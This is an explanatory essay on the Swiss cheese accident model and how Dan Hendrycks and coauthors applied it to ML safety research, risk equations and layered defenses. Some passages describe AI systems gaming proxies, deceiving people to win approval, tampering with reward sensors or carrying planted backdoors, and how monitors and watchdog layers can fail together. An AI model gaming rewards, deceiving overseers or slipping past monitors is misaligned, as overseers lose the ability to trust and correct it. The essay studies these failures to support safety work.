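# The Swiss Cheese Model in AI Safety Research: Dan Hendrycks and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

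## What the Swiss cheese model says

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems that have safeguards. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it from the late 1980s onward while studying disasters in nuclear power, shipping, spaceflight and rail. The model represents each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, mostly solid but with some holes. A single hole rarely matters because the next slice usually stops whatever gets through. An accident can happen only when holes in all the slices line up.

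Safety staff in aviation and medicine have used the Swiss cheese model for decades. In 2021 four machine-learning researchers applied it to AI in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", treating lines of research as the slices. The first author, Dan Hendrycks, was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. His coauthors were Jacob Steinhardt, who taught statistics at Berkeley; Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google and was known for breaking other researchers' defenses of neural networks; and John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI.

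Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behavior rule by rule, and a system that does well in training can still behave badly elsewhere. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe the purpose of alignment research as finding techniques that keep AI systems from causing harm.

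The model uses several terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of potential harm. A layer is a safeguard between a particular hazard and the people it could hurt. In *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the hazard is surgery on the wrong side of the body. The layers include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the site on first meeting the patient, and a check of the record in the operating room. None of these would protect against an infected wound. AI researchers often call the holes failure modes, an engineering term that Dung and Mai define as conditions in which there is a real chance that a technique does not provide safety. A failure mode exists whether or not harm follows. For example, a thick beard is a failure mode of a face mask even when nobody nearby is ill.

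### From a paper napkin to the cheese

Reason's interest in accidents grew out of small mistakes at home. *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), describes the mistake that started it. In the early 1970s, Reason spooned cat food into the teapot while a kettle was boiling and a Burmese cat was loudly demanding food. The slip interested him because it was not random. He had been doing two similar tasks at once and had carried out part of one in place of part of the other. He began to collect such errors.

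The disasters of the 1980s shifted the study of error from kitchens to organizations. Official investigations of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross station in London found that the staff on the spot had inherited defects from designers and managers. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) supported this with figures from the American nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analyzed 180 reports of significant events and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems accounted for 52 percent of them, faulty design for 33 percent and faulty manufacture for 7 percent. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent. That matches a narrow count that includes only failures to follow procedures, which were 16 percent of the human performance problems. Adding miscommunication,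 another 6 percent of those problems, would raise the operators' share only to about 11 percent.

The drawing dates from an evening in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who was staying with Reason, sketched a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub. Reason added the holes. The version Reason published in 1990 has five planes: senior decision makers, line management, the preconditions for work (such as trained staff and reliable equipment), the productive activity itself, and the defenses. The first four are parts of an organization's normal operations, and only the last is a safeguard in the ordinary sense.

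Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. Larouzee and Le Coze date the finished version to a medical article of 2000, which seems a little late. Reason had printed a figure called Swiss cheese in 1998, and Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, finds the image on page 12 of the 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. Five pages later, the book has a fuller version, in which a triangle beneath the slices shows the workplace and organizational conditions that produce the holes. The simpler version, in which every slice is a defense, became famous, but Hopkins points out that it doesn't show where the holes come from.

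### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason's texts explain where the holes come from. *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his book *Human Error* (1990), already distinguishes active from latent failures, and his *British Medical Journal* article *Human error* (2000) states the distinction most plainly. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse's slip, a pilot's misjudgment or a broken rule. They take effect at once, and the holes they make usually close soon. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another, and the explosion followed.

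Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff build into a system, often years before anything goes wrong. Some make errors more likely, as understaffing and time pressure do. Others are long-lasting holes in the system's defenses, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Reason first wrote of latent "errors" and "failures" but changed the word to "conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, a hospital may have good reasons to buy one brand of pump and still acquire that pump's defects.

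Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", which a body carries without symptoms until some outside stress sets them off. He argued that safety staff can look for latent conditions in advance, whereas they can hardly foresee the particular slip that triggers a disaster. His 2000 article compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

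Reason acknowledged in 1990 that his terms were still too vague for a workable theory. He added that the metaphor would be worthless if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident, and only for that accident. Much later he conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said it had never been a scientific model of that kind. It is better to treat it as a way of organizing an investigation than as a theory that accident statistics have confirmed.

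### How the holes line up

The holes in the model move, unlike those in real cheese. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes the gaps in defenses as continually opening, closing and shifting with local circumstances. An accident requires the gaps to briefly form a continuous path, which Reason called an accident trajectory. Retellings often alter this slightly. In the summary in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), the holes open and close at random. Reason's wording also allows for one local circumstance to open holes in several slices at once.

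Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson, have dismissed the model as no different from a row of dominoes. Hopkins replies that the fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas a hole in a slice is necessary for the accident but not sufficient to cause it. Nothing in the model implies that the failure of one slice makes the next one fail. The path to an accident also does not have to include a mistake by anyone at the front line. No unsafe act by the crew contributed to the loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and Hopkins traces both losses to decisions that managers had made before launch.

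### An infection passes through the slices

Protection against Covid-19 is a familiar example of the model. Mackay (2020), in *The Swiss Cheese Respiratory Virus Defence*, turned Reason's picture into an infographic that circulated widely during the pandemic. The Irish Times' *The Swiss cheese model of Covid-19 defence* lists layers including distancing, masks, hand-washing, testing and tracing, ventilation and government messaging. Vaccines later added another layer.

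Suppose one person at an office meeting carries the virus, the hazard in this example. She took a test that morning, but it was too early in the infection to detect anything. The chairs are two meters apart, but this helps less than it should because the air in the room hardly moves. A contractor sealed the windows during a renovation six years ago, which is a latent condition and may not have been anyone's error at the time. Halfway through the meeting she pulls down her mask to drink coffee, an active failure that lasts a minute or two. The colleague opposite was vaccinated long ago and his protection has faded, so he catches the virus. If the windows had opened, or if she had kept her mask on, he might well not have caught it. Lowering the mask was a true cause, but an investigator who stopped there would miss the sealed windows, which will still be a problem at the next meeting.

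Suppose, using invented numbers, that distancing fails to stop the virus in 50 percent of encounters, masks fail in 40 percent and vaccination fails in 30 percent. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, all three fail together in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 percent of encounters, compared with 30 percent for vaccination, the best single layer. Now suppose that the head of the office doesn't take the virus seriously. People crowd together, leave their masks at home and skip their boosters, so the layers tend to fail for the same people on the same days. In the worst case, distancing and masks fail in every encounter in which vaccination fails. All three then fail together in 30 percent of encounters, so distancing and masks add no protection beyond vaccination.

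Reason saw this problem and in 1998 traced it to poor safety culture. Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that shape how an organization deals with danger. The layers of a well-defended system are spread across an organization, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and he thought culture was the only plausible candidate. One of his examples is the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s, when captains were promoted for how shiny their ships were. Crews removed the armored watertight doors and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed but no longer kept out water. Hopkins goes further than Reason. He argues that major accidents mostly happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, often because of a few causes in the organization. He therefore thinks most of them are not the freak coincidences that multiplying small probabilities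 would suggest.

### Defense in depth, redundancy and the Swiss cheese model

Writers on safety often conflate these three ideas. Defense in depth is the design principle of providing several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The phrase comes from military planning, where defenders who may lose the front line prepare further positions behind it. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, which they protected with cooling equipment, automatic systems that respond to dangerous pressures and temperatures, and heavy confinement around the whole reactor. Larouzee and Le Coze trace Wreathall's overlapping planes to this engineering tradition.

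Redundancy is a narrower idea. It means duplicating one function, as when a plant installs a second cooling pump in case the first breaks down. The spare protects against a worn bearing, but if both pumps draw on the same tank, an empty tank stops both. Reason's definition of defenses in depth therefore requires diversity as well as redundancy. A mask and a vaccine, for example, are less likely to fail for the same reason than two masks worn together, because they work by different means. Dung and Mai, however, use "redundant" even for alignment techniques that may work quite differently, provided that each one should be enough for safety without the others.

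The Swiss cheese model explains how accidents get through existing defenses. Reason applied it mainly to organizational accidents, which are rare, very destructive, and involve many people at different levels of a company. His main aim was to get investigators to ask how and why the defenses failed rather than who made a mistake. AI researchers mostly use the model to recommend more layers of defense. Dung and Mai cite Reason's 2000 article to argue for combining several alignment techniques, and they report that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind invoke defense in depth when describing their approaches to safety.

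The recommendation is a fair inference from the picture, and Reason did call for more effective defenses, but not everyone draws the same lesson. Perneger gave health professionals who knew the model a questionnaire showing the diagram without its labels. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

Reason himself had doubts about adding more and more defenses. In 1990 he wrote that more "engineering fixes" could not solve the problems that remained in well-protected technologies, and a chapter of his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, is titled "Dangerous defences". He worried that every added layer makes it harder for operators to see what is happening inside the system. They sit further from the hazard and go years without an accident, while latent conditions build up that no single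 person can notice.

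## Four research areas as layers in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Machine learning in 2021 had few defenses, unlike the industries Reason worried about, which kept adding them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists research that might supply more, organized as twelve problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Most of the paper is an ordinary research agenda. The Swiss cheese model appears only near the end, to illustrate why the field should work on all four areas at once.

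### The case for starting early

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" begins by citing a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller estimated that about 75 percent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. Anyone who takes up safety later has to work around choices that are hard to undo. The paper gives the example of the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool with no thought of security. After decades of patches, its protection is still incomplete and increasingly complicated.

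The 75 percent figure should not carry much weight in an argument about AI, because Frola and Miller were writing about the purchase of aircraft, and a company can retrain a model more easily than an air force can redesign a plane. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also argues for an early start because safety methods need the test of time as well as expert review. In the 19th century, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem, which concerns how many colors a map needs, and years passed before anyone found the flaw.

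"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that existing software engineering methods are unlikely to fill the gap. Programmers can read ordinary code, test it one module at a time and fix a bug with a short patch. They can't do the same with a neural network, because its behavior comes from a huge number of numerical weights adjusted by an algorithm, not from separate modules or lines of code. Engineers had faced a similar problem when safety methods for electromechanical hardware failed to cover the new difficulties that software introduced.

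"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also warns that competition can compromise safety. To keep pace with its rivals, Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months then killed 346 people. Regulators usually act only after such a disaster, and they may hold back for fear of falling behind other countries. The paper proposes a larger community of safety researchers. If these researchers have cheap safety methods ready, companies have less reason to cut corners and regulators can demand more.

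### Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

A footnote illustrates the areas' different roles, using a wet floor as the hazard. Monitoring corresponds to people heeding a warning sign and staying off the floor. Robustness corresponds to young adults being less likely than old people to be harmed by a fall. Systemic safety corresponds to a fan that dries the floor. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, but "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes it as making the AI system itself less hazardous.

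Robustness means withstanding hazards, both rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, must recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each such case is rare, but there are many of them, and in 2021 petabytes of driving data had not made cars reliable in these situations. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested benchmarks full of extreme simulated events, so that researchers could find a system's breaking point before anyone relied on it. It also called for research on attacks beyond changes to an image that are too small to see, since a criminal trying to get malware past a detector doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program.

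Monitoring is about detecting hazards. Anomaly detectors should warn operators of unfamiliar inputs and new kinds of misuse, without so many false alarms that the operators stop paying attention. A model's outputs should also accurately reflect what the model has learned. This includes calibration, which means that when a model gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Monitoring should also uncover hidden functionality. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data of a face recognition system could train it to open a door for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry, while it behaves normally for everyone else. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes planting such functions to test whether detection methods find them.

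Alignment is the largest area, with five problems. Developers need better ways of representing what people value (value learning), because clicks and viewing time are easy to measure but wellbeing is not. A system that has learned about values may still not act on them. It may game its objective, or the objective may rest on a moral mistake that only philosophical work, which the paper calls value clarification, would correct. Finally, a system may cause unintended harm, and one research direction for reducing it is to design agents that prefer easily reversible actions.

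Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use AI. A reliable model can still do harm if a hacker takes over the ordinary software around it or if a government uses it rashly in a crisis. Nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, but misunderstandings still led to several close calls. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed using machine learning to strengthen cybersecurity and to help leaders make decisions. For example, researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only data from before a historic event and checking whether it predicts the event.

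An early version of the paper called this area "External Safety", and it is somewhat separate from the others. A preview in plainer language, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), covered only robustness, monitoring and alignment.

### What the Swiss cheese figure depicts

The figure's caption reads "A Swiss cheese model of ML Safety research", and its slices are avenues of research. In Reason's model, each slice is a defense already in place. A paper on anomaly detection protects nobody until a company builds a detector from it and takes the alarms seriously. According to the caption, pursuing several avenues "creates multiple layers of protection", which leaves out that step, though "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does call the picture "highly simplified".

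As advice to spread research effort, it holds up well. Nobody in 2021 could be sure which hazards would matter most, and an area without researchers will have no safeguards to offer when somebody needs them. An appendix gives the advice more substance. It sets the twelve problems against five kinds of hazard:

- known dangers that people only partly understand
- dangers nobody has identified
- behavior that emerges as systems grow
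- rare extreme events
- adversaries and deception

According to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", at least one problem from each of the four areas helps reduce each of the five hazards in its table, and anomaly detection helps against all five. The paper has no measurements to support these judgments, but the table is closer to Reason's model than the figure is, because it places several layers in front of a particular hazard.

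The figure doesn't show how much effort each area should get, but the appendix rates each problem by importance, neglect and tractability, meaning how much progress researchers can expect. Adversarial robustness scores lowest on neglect because it was already among the most popular topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity gets top marks for both neglect and tractability. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" warns against following these ratings too closely, since the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded if everybody did.

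Nobody can calculate a probability of safety from the figure either, because a field of research has no failure rate. In the Covid-19 example, each layer had a failure rate against the same hazard, so the rates could be multiplied. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also describes the areas as "interconnected and interdependent", which is a reason to expect that some of the resulting safeguards would fail together.

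### Why alignment alone would not be enough

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues in its conclusion that safety requires research in all four areas. A system with the wrong objective may be unsafe without any outside cause, so the field needs alignment. Even a system with a good objective may pursue the wrong goal if a rare event puts it in a situation that its training did not prepare it for, and an attacker may feed it misleading inputs. Robustness is meant to deal with both problems. An attacker may also seize control of the software the system runs on, which systemic safety is meant to address. Monitoring is meant to detect dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed and misuse by users with bad intentions.

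This shows that alignment is not sufficient, at least as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the word. A broader definition, which calls a system aligned only if it keeps to its goal under every possible input, already includes much of robustness. Compromised software is a problem under either definition, because an attacker who controls the computer can replace the system's goals.

The argument is weaker support for the claim that the field needs each of the other three areas. Hendrycks and his coauthors assume success in alignment and ask what could still go wrong, but they don't do the same for the other areas. A company with perfect monitoring might get by with poor alignment by shutting down every bad system in time, although it could end up with few systems to use. In practice no area is close to perfect, which is a better reason to work on several. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"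 describes its list of four areas as non-exhaustive.

### Proxy gaming across the areas

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while missing the goal itself. The paper retells the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In a boat racing game, an AI agent got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

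Developers who want a chatbot to be helpful can't measure helpfulness directly, so they train a second neural network to predict which answers people will approve of, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Whenever the scoring network wrongly favors some kind of answer, training pushes the chatbot toward that kind of answer. This is much like an attack on the scoring network, so methods that make networks robust to attackers should also help.

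Monitoring is needed because human approval is itself a proxy, and a chatbot can win approval by deceiving people. An anomaly detector could flag unexpected behavior and help operators decide when to step in, while research on honest outputs could reduce the deception. Within alignment, value learning could provide a better score from the start, and value clarification could help correct the score if the developers were wrong about what they should want.

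Hendrycks and colleagues describe progress in robustness and monitoring as key to reducing proxy gaming. Systemic safety can also help, although they do not draw that connection. The proxy is a score that a computer has to calculate, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its points. Better computer security would make such tampering harder.

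In 2022 Hendrycks returned to the subject in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts written with Thomas Woodside, and concluded that proxy gaming was "not clearly an area in its own right". Work on it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functions, applied to systems that make a sequence of decisions. This overlap means that results may be useful in several areas, but it also complicates the Swiss cheese model, because layers that rely on the same anomaly detector share its weaknesses.

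### The agendas before and after 2021

Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 paper, which illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. Disabling its vision would be reward hacking, another name for proxy gaming. The other problems are supervising the robot when thorough checks are impractical, letting it experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and preparing it for places unlike those it trained in. *Concrete Problems* deals only with accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 paper as broader in scope because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

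The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already contains the idea of layered safety, though it doesn't mention the Swiss cheese model. It lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking and suggests that developers might combine them. One is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that sets off an alarm if exploited. Another is to use several reward functions at once. The paper warns that some bad behavior might still fool all the reward functions together, which is an instance of the main objection to layered safety.

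The Pragmatic AI Safety posts reexamined the 2021 areas in terms of existential risks, which could permanently cut short humanity's potential. They also included criticisms of each area, such as that detecting a rogue AI is useless if nobody can stop it by then, and that anomaly detection often only protects against dangers it would be better to prevent. Hendrycks added other topics, including cooperation between AI systems, which he described as a form of defense in depth that makes many hazards less likely or less severe without decisively solving any.

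In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied the phrase "defense in depth" to all four areas and tied each area to a term in an equation for risk. They also gave more attention to conditions that affect every safeguard but are not safeguards themselves, such as safety culture, the resources of safety teams and pressure from competitors.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), again with Hendrycks as first author, also uses the Swiss cheese model but with different slices, including safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. These are much closer to Reason's slices than the research areas were, because a company can adopt all of them and an outsider can ask how well each one works there. Safety culture is an odd choice, however, because Reason singled it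 out as the thing that could open holes in every slice at once.

### Drawing a third of the field into safety

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) was also meant to recruit researchers. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that "over one third" of the machine-learning research community should work on safety problems. The paper's problems would need thousands of researchers, far more than the small group already concerned about existential risk, so Hendrycks planned to attract people with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. The paper avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly leaves existential risk implicit, in some places using the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

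That purpose helps explain the choice of the Swiss cheese model. A researcher who already studies image recognition or malware can work on one layer without first accepting any view about superintelligence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* later set a similar target for AI companies, with at least 30 percent of their research scientists working on safety. It also put the ratio of published safety papers to general capabilities papers at one to fifty, so the target was far off.

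Safety research has grown, though it is unclear how much the paper contributed. A review of research published up to November 2023, summarized in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, found that the yearly number of safety papers had risen steadily since 2016. Most of the work was practical, and very little of it explicitly addressed human extinction. Hendrycks had hoped for this kind of growth.

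Some of the paper's targets now look very dated. For systems that reason about values, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested aiming for a high score in the philosophy olympiad, just as others were then aiming for one in the mathematics olympiad. In November 2026, AIhub reported that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the aid of an AI model.

The problems themselves have lasted better. Attackers can still get around models' restrictions, and monitoring still misses some bad behavior. In its section on systemic safety, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called the severity of automated cyberattacks speculative, but current models can hack. Alignment researchers have partly returned to older ideas. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists inverse reinforcement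 learning, a method of inferring goals from behavior that Hendrycks described as neglected in 2021. It also has a separate heading for scalable oversight, a problem raised in 2016 about how to supervise work that people cannot practically check themselves.

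## Layered defense in Hendrycks's textbook

Hendrycks returned to layered defense in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its fourth chapter treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, the study of how systems of all kinds cause accidents and how designers can prevent them. Hendrycks prefers the field's general principles to direct analogies with aircraft or nuclear weapons, because a precaution that suits one technology may leave gaps in another. The chapter puts numbers on layers, which was not possible with the 2021 paper's figure. It also recommends the Swiss cheese model and, a few pages later, criticizes it severely.

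### The disaster risk equation

The classic formula for the risk from a hazard multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. A volcano that is likely to erupt poses little risk if nobody lives near it. Hendrycks adds two more factors and sums the result over every hazard h that a system presents:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

In the wet floor example, probability is the chance that someone who walks on the floor will slip. Severity depends on the floor, since marble is harder than carpet. Exposure rises with the number of people who cross the floor and the time it stays wet, and vulnerability is higher for people with brittle bones. Hendrycks offers the equation as a guide to thinking, not as a rigorous calculation. Because the factors multiply, halving both exposure and vulnerability would cut the risk to a quarter, provided that neither change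 makes another factor worse.

Three of the research areas correspond to parts of the equation. Robustness reduces the vulnerability of AI systems to attack. Monitoring reduces exposure, because operators who can see a hazard can avoid it. Control, which replaces the 2021 paper's alignment area, reduces both probability and severity, for example by weakening a system's drive to gain power. Systemic safety addresses the AI system's surroundings instead, for example through information security that keeps criminals away from autonomous weapons.

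Hendrycks sorts the remedies for proxy gaming in the same way. Monitoring for unusual behavior reduces exposure, and giving the system less power reduces the hazard level. Using a more accurate proxy and depending less on AI both reduce vulnerability.

The chapter calls it crucial to pursue robustness, monitoring and control together. The equation alone doesn't establish this, because if researchers could bring any one factor to zero for some hazard, the others would no longer matter for that hazard. The case for working on all of them also depends on the judgment that no factor will get close to zero.

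### Nines of reliability

A system's reliability, p, is the probability that it works correctly. Figures such as 99.9 percent and 99.99 percent look almost the same, so Hendrycks converts them into "nines of reliability", a unit that the mathematician Terence Tao proposed in 2021:

k = −log10(1 − p)

The chapter's example is a self-driving car that makes a series of decisions.

| Reliability | Chance of a mistake in each decision | Nines (k) | Expected number of decisions before a mistake |
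|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes the expected time before failure ten times longer. Going from 50 to 75 percent only doubles it, although the increase in percentage points is much larger.

The expected time is only an average. If the decisions are independent, a car with three nines has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first thousand decisions. Heavy use also increases the number of mistakes, so a chatbot with three nines that answers a million requests a day would get about a thousand wrong every day.

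Nines measure the probability of failure, not how much harm a failure does. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but the car's mistakes may kill someone, while the program's only lose games. For a failure that would permanently destroy society, Hendrycks equates the expected time before failure with the expected lifespan of civilization, so one more nine would make that lifespan ten times longer. This is true only if nothing else would end civilization sooner.

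### Defense in depth among eight design principles

The chapter lists eight principles of safe design. They are redundancy (backup components), separation of duties (nobody can misuse the whole system alone), least privilege (each agent gets only the access its task requires), fail-safes (a system that breaks does so harmlessly), antifragility (learning from failures), negative feedback (damping a process that runs out of control), transparency (operators understand the system well enough to use it safely) and defense in depth.

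The list describes defense in depth as combining several of these principles, but the fuller discussion uses the term in its usual sense of several layers of protection. *Safe Design Principles*, a page of review questions on the book's website, gives the example of someone who checks a boat's condition before a trip, and also learns to swim and wears a life jacket.

Checking the boat is a preventative measure, which makes an accident less likely. The life jacket is a protective measure, which limits the harm if the boat sinks anyway. In the risk equation, preventative measures reduce probability or exposure, and protective measures reduce severity or vulnerability. Hendrycks thinks prevention is usually more efficient but warns against relying on it. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments that many people thought made it unsinkable, but it carried too few lifeboats for everyone aboard,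 partly because its designers expected the boats to ferry passengers to another ship rather than hold everyone at once.

In a bow tie diagram, engineers put the accident in the middle, preventative measures on the left and protective measures on the right. The side a measure goes on depends on which event they put in the middle. In the chapter's bow tie for proxy gaming, anomaly detection is on the protective side because operators use it to limit the damage once the gaming has begun. Earlier in the chapter, Hendrycks describes the same kind of monitoring as a way to reduce exposure, which would make it preventative. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a company that treated them as two layers would be counting the same detector twice.

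Layers can also weaken each other. Hendrycks gives the example of a person who avoids a virus by seeing very few people. The person's immune system, another layer of defense, may become weaker from so little exposure to germs.

### Three layers that each stop 90 percent

The chapter uses the Swiss cheese model to illustrate defense in depth. Hendrycks writes that in many cases it seems reasonable to assume a new layer eliminates about 90 percent of the remaining risks, which adds one nine of reliability.

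The example has three layers. Adversarial fine-tuning, a further round of training, teaches a model to reject harmful requests and filters out 90 percent of them. An "artificial conscience" makes the system less likely to sacrifice human wellbeing to its objective, though it fails 10 percent of the time. AI watchdogs monitor systems in use and catch misbehavior nine times out of ten. If these layers all face the same hazard and fail independently, the probability that all three fail is

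0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Together they would be 99.9 percent reliable, or three nines.

The phrase "still present" matters here. A watchdog that catches 90 percent of the cases that have already got past the other two layers does add a full nine, and no assumption of independence is necessary. The general rule is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

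Testing the watchdog separately, however, measures how often it misses misbehavior in general. The misbehavior that gets past fine-tuning and the conscience may be harder than average to catch. If the watchdog catches only half of it, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or about 2.3 nines. To use the miss rate from the separate test, the developer has to assume that the three defenses fail independently.

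The three layers may also not face the same hazard. Hendrycks writes that the defenses "aim at largely different areas", the first at robustness, the second at control and the third at monitoring. (The remark follows a later example with four layers, but it describes these three.) Harmful requests come from users, whereas the artificial conscience restrains a system whose own objective leads it to do harm.

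Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system faces 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 situations in which its objective conflicts with people's wellbeing. Fine-tuning lets through 100 of the requests, and the conscience lets through 100 of the conflicts. If the watchdogs catch 90 percent of what remains, 20 of the 2,000 hazards get through. The system is then 99 percent reliable, which is two nines rather than three, because each hazard meets only two of the three layers.

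The three could still serve as layers of defense against a single hazard, such as a user who wants help making a poison. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, the conscience may stop it, and if that fails too, a watchdog may flag the answer. The developer would have to show that each layer works against this kind of request and that no single clever wording gets past all of them. Dung and Mai later examined such shared failures among alignment techniques.

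The chapter's other example concerns emergent capabilities, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. It has four layers:

- increasing computing power gradually, for example threefold from one training run to the next instead of tenfold, so that fewer new abilities appear at once
- screening each model for hazardous abilities, with tests of its behavior and of its internal representations
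- releasing it to more and more users in stages
- looking for anomalies after release

This fits the Swiss cheese model better because every layer deals with the same hazard. Gradual scaling differs slightly from the other layers because it reduces the number of dangerous abilities they have to deal with, rather than stopping any itself. Hendrycks expects many defenses to improve reliability by "many nines" but gives no failure rates for these four. The four layers may also share a weakness. If nobody has imagined a certain ability, the screening tests may not look for it, and staff may not recognize signs of it during a staged release.

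### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Hendrycks recommends the Swiss cheese model but then writes that safety engineers largely consider it "overly simplistic and outdated". The same criticism applies to bow ties and fault trees, which start with an accident and work backward to its possible causes. He classes all of these as component failure models, which explain accidents as chains of failed parts or human errors, and raises three objections to them.

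An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, as in Hendrycks's account of the 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander had thrusters to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to detect the landing, so that the software could turn the thrusters off. The legs were folded away for most of the journey. When they extended above the surface, the sensors registered the movement as a landing, and the software switched off the thrusters too early.

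This example counts strongly against looking for broken parts, but less strongly against Reason, because his latent conditions include weaknesses that designers build into a system. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model could still ask why design reviews and tests missed the interaction. The interaction is hard to foresee because an engineer who checks the legs, sensors and software one at a time may find no flaw in any of them.

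Causes can also be circular. An AI system that ranks advertisements may measure their relevance by how many clicks they get, but people click more on whatever is at the top. If the system does not correct enough for this effect, it may keep an irrelevant advertisement at the top because of clicks that the advertisement gets from being there. Singling out one click or one ranking as the root cause makes little sense.

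The remaining objection is that some causes are spread throughout a system. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, the organizer can ask those guests to be more careful next time, but a bigger room or a shorter guest list would probably work better. No one could prove that crowding caused any particular spill, and if one guest had been more careful, another would probably have spilled something. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a page of review questions on the book's website, makes the same point that blocking one path to an accident may do little good when there are many others.

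### Safeguards that add complexity

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory raises a problem for layered defense in particular. Hendrycks presents it as the theory that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people manage them. The parts of a complex system interact in too many ways for anyone to predict every failure, and tight coupling lets trouble in one part spread quickly to others.

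A new safeguard also adds a component that interacts with the rest of the system. Operators with several monitoring systems may get contradictory instructions and not know which to believe. People may also become less careful when they think a machine has taken over part of their job. For instance, if a company's reviewers relaxed because an AI monitor was running, the monitor would have to catch everything they now missed before it added any safety.

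Other researchers are more optimistic. They point to air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which operate hazardous technology with few accidents, and credit habits such as studying near misses and letting any employee raise an alarm. Hendrycks considers the debate unsettled, since a near miss can be evidence of either good safeguards or good luck. Unlike AI companies, the organizations in these examples have operators who understand the technology almost completely and processes that have changed little for decades, so their success may not carry over easily to AI.

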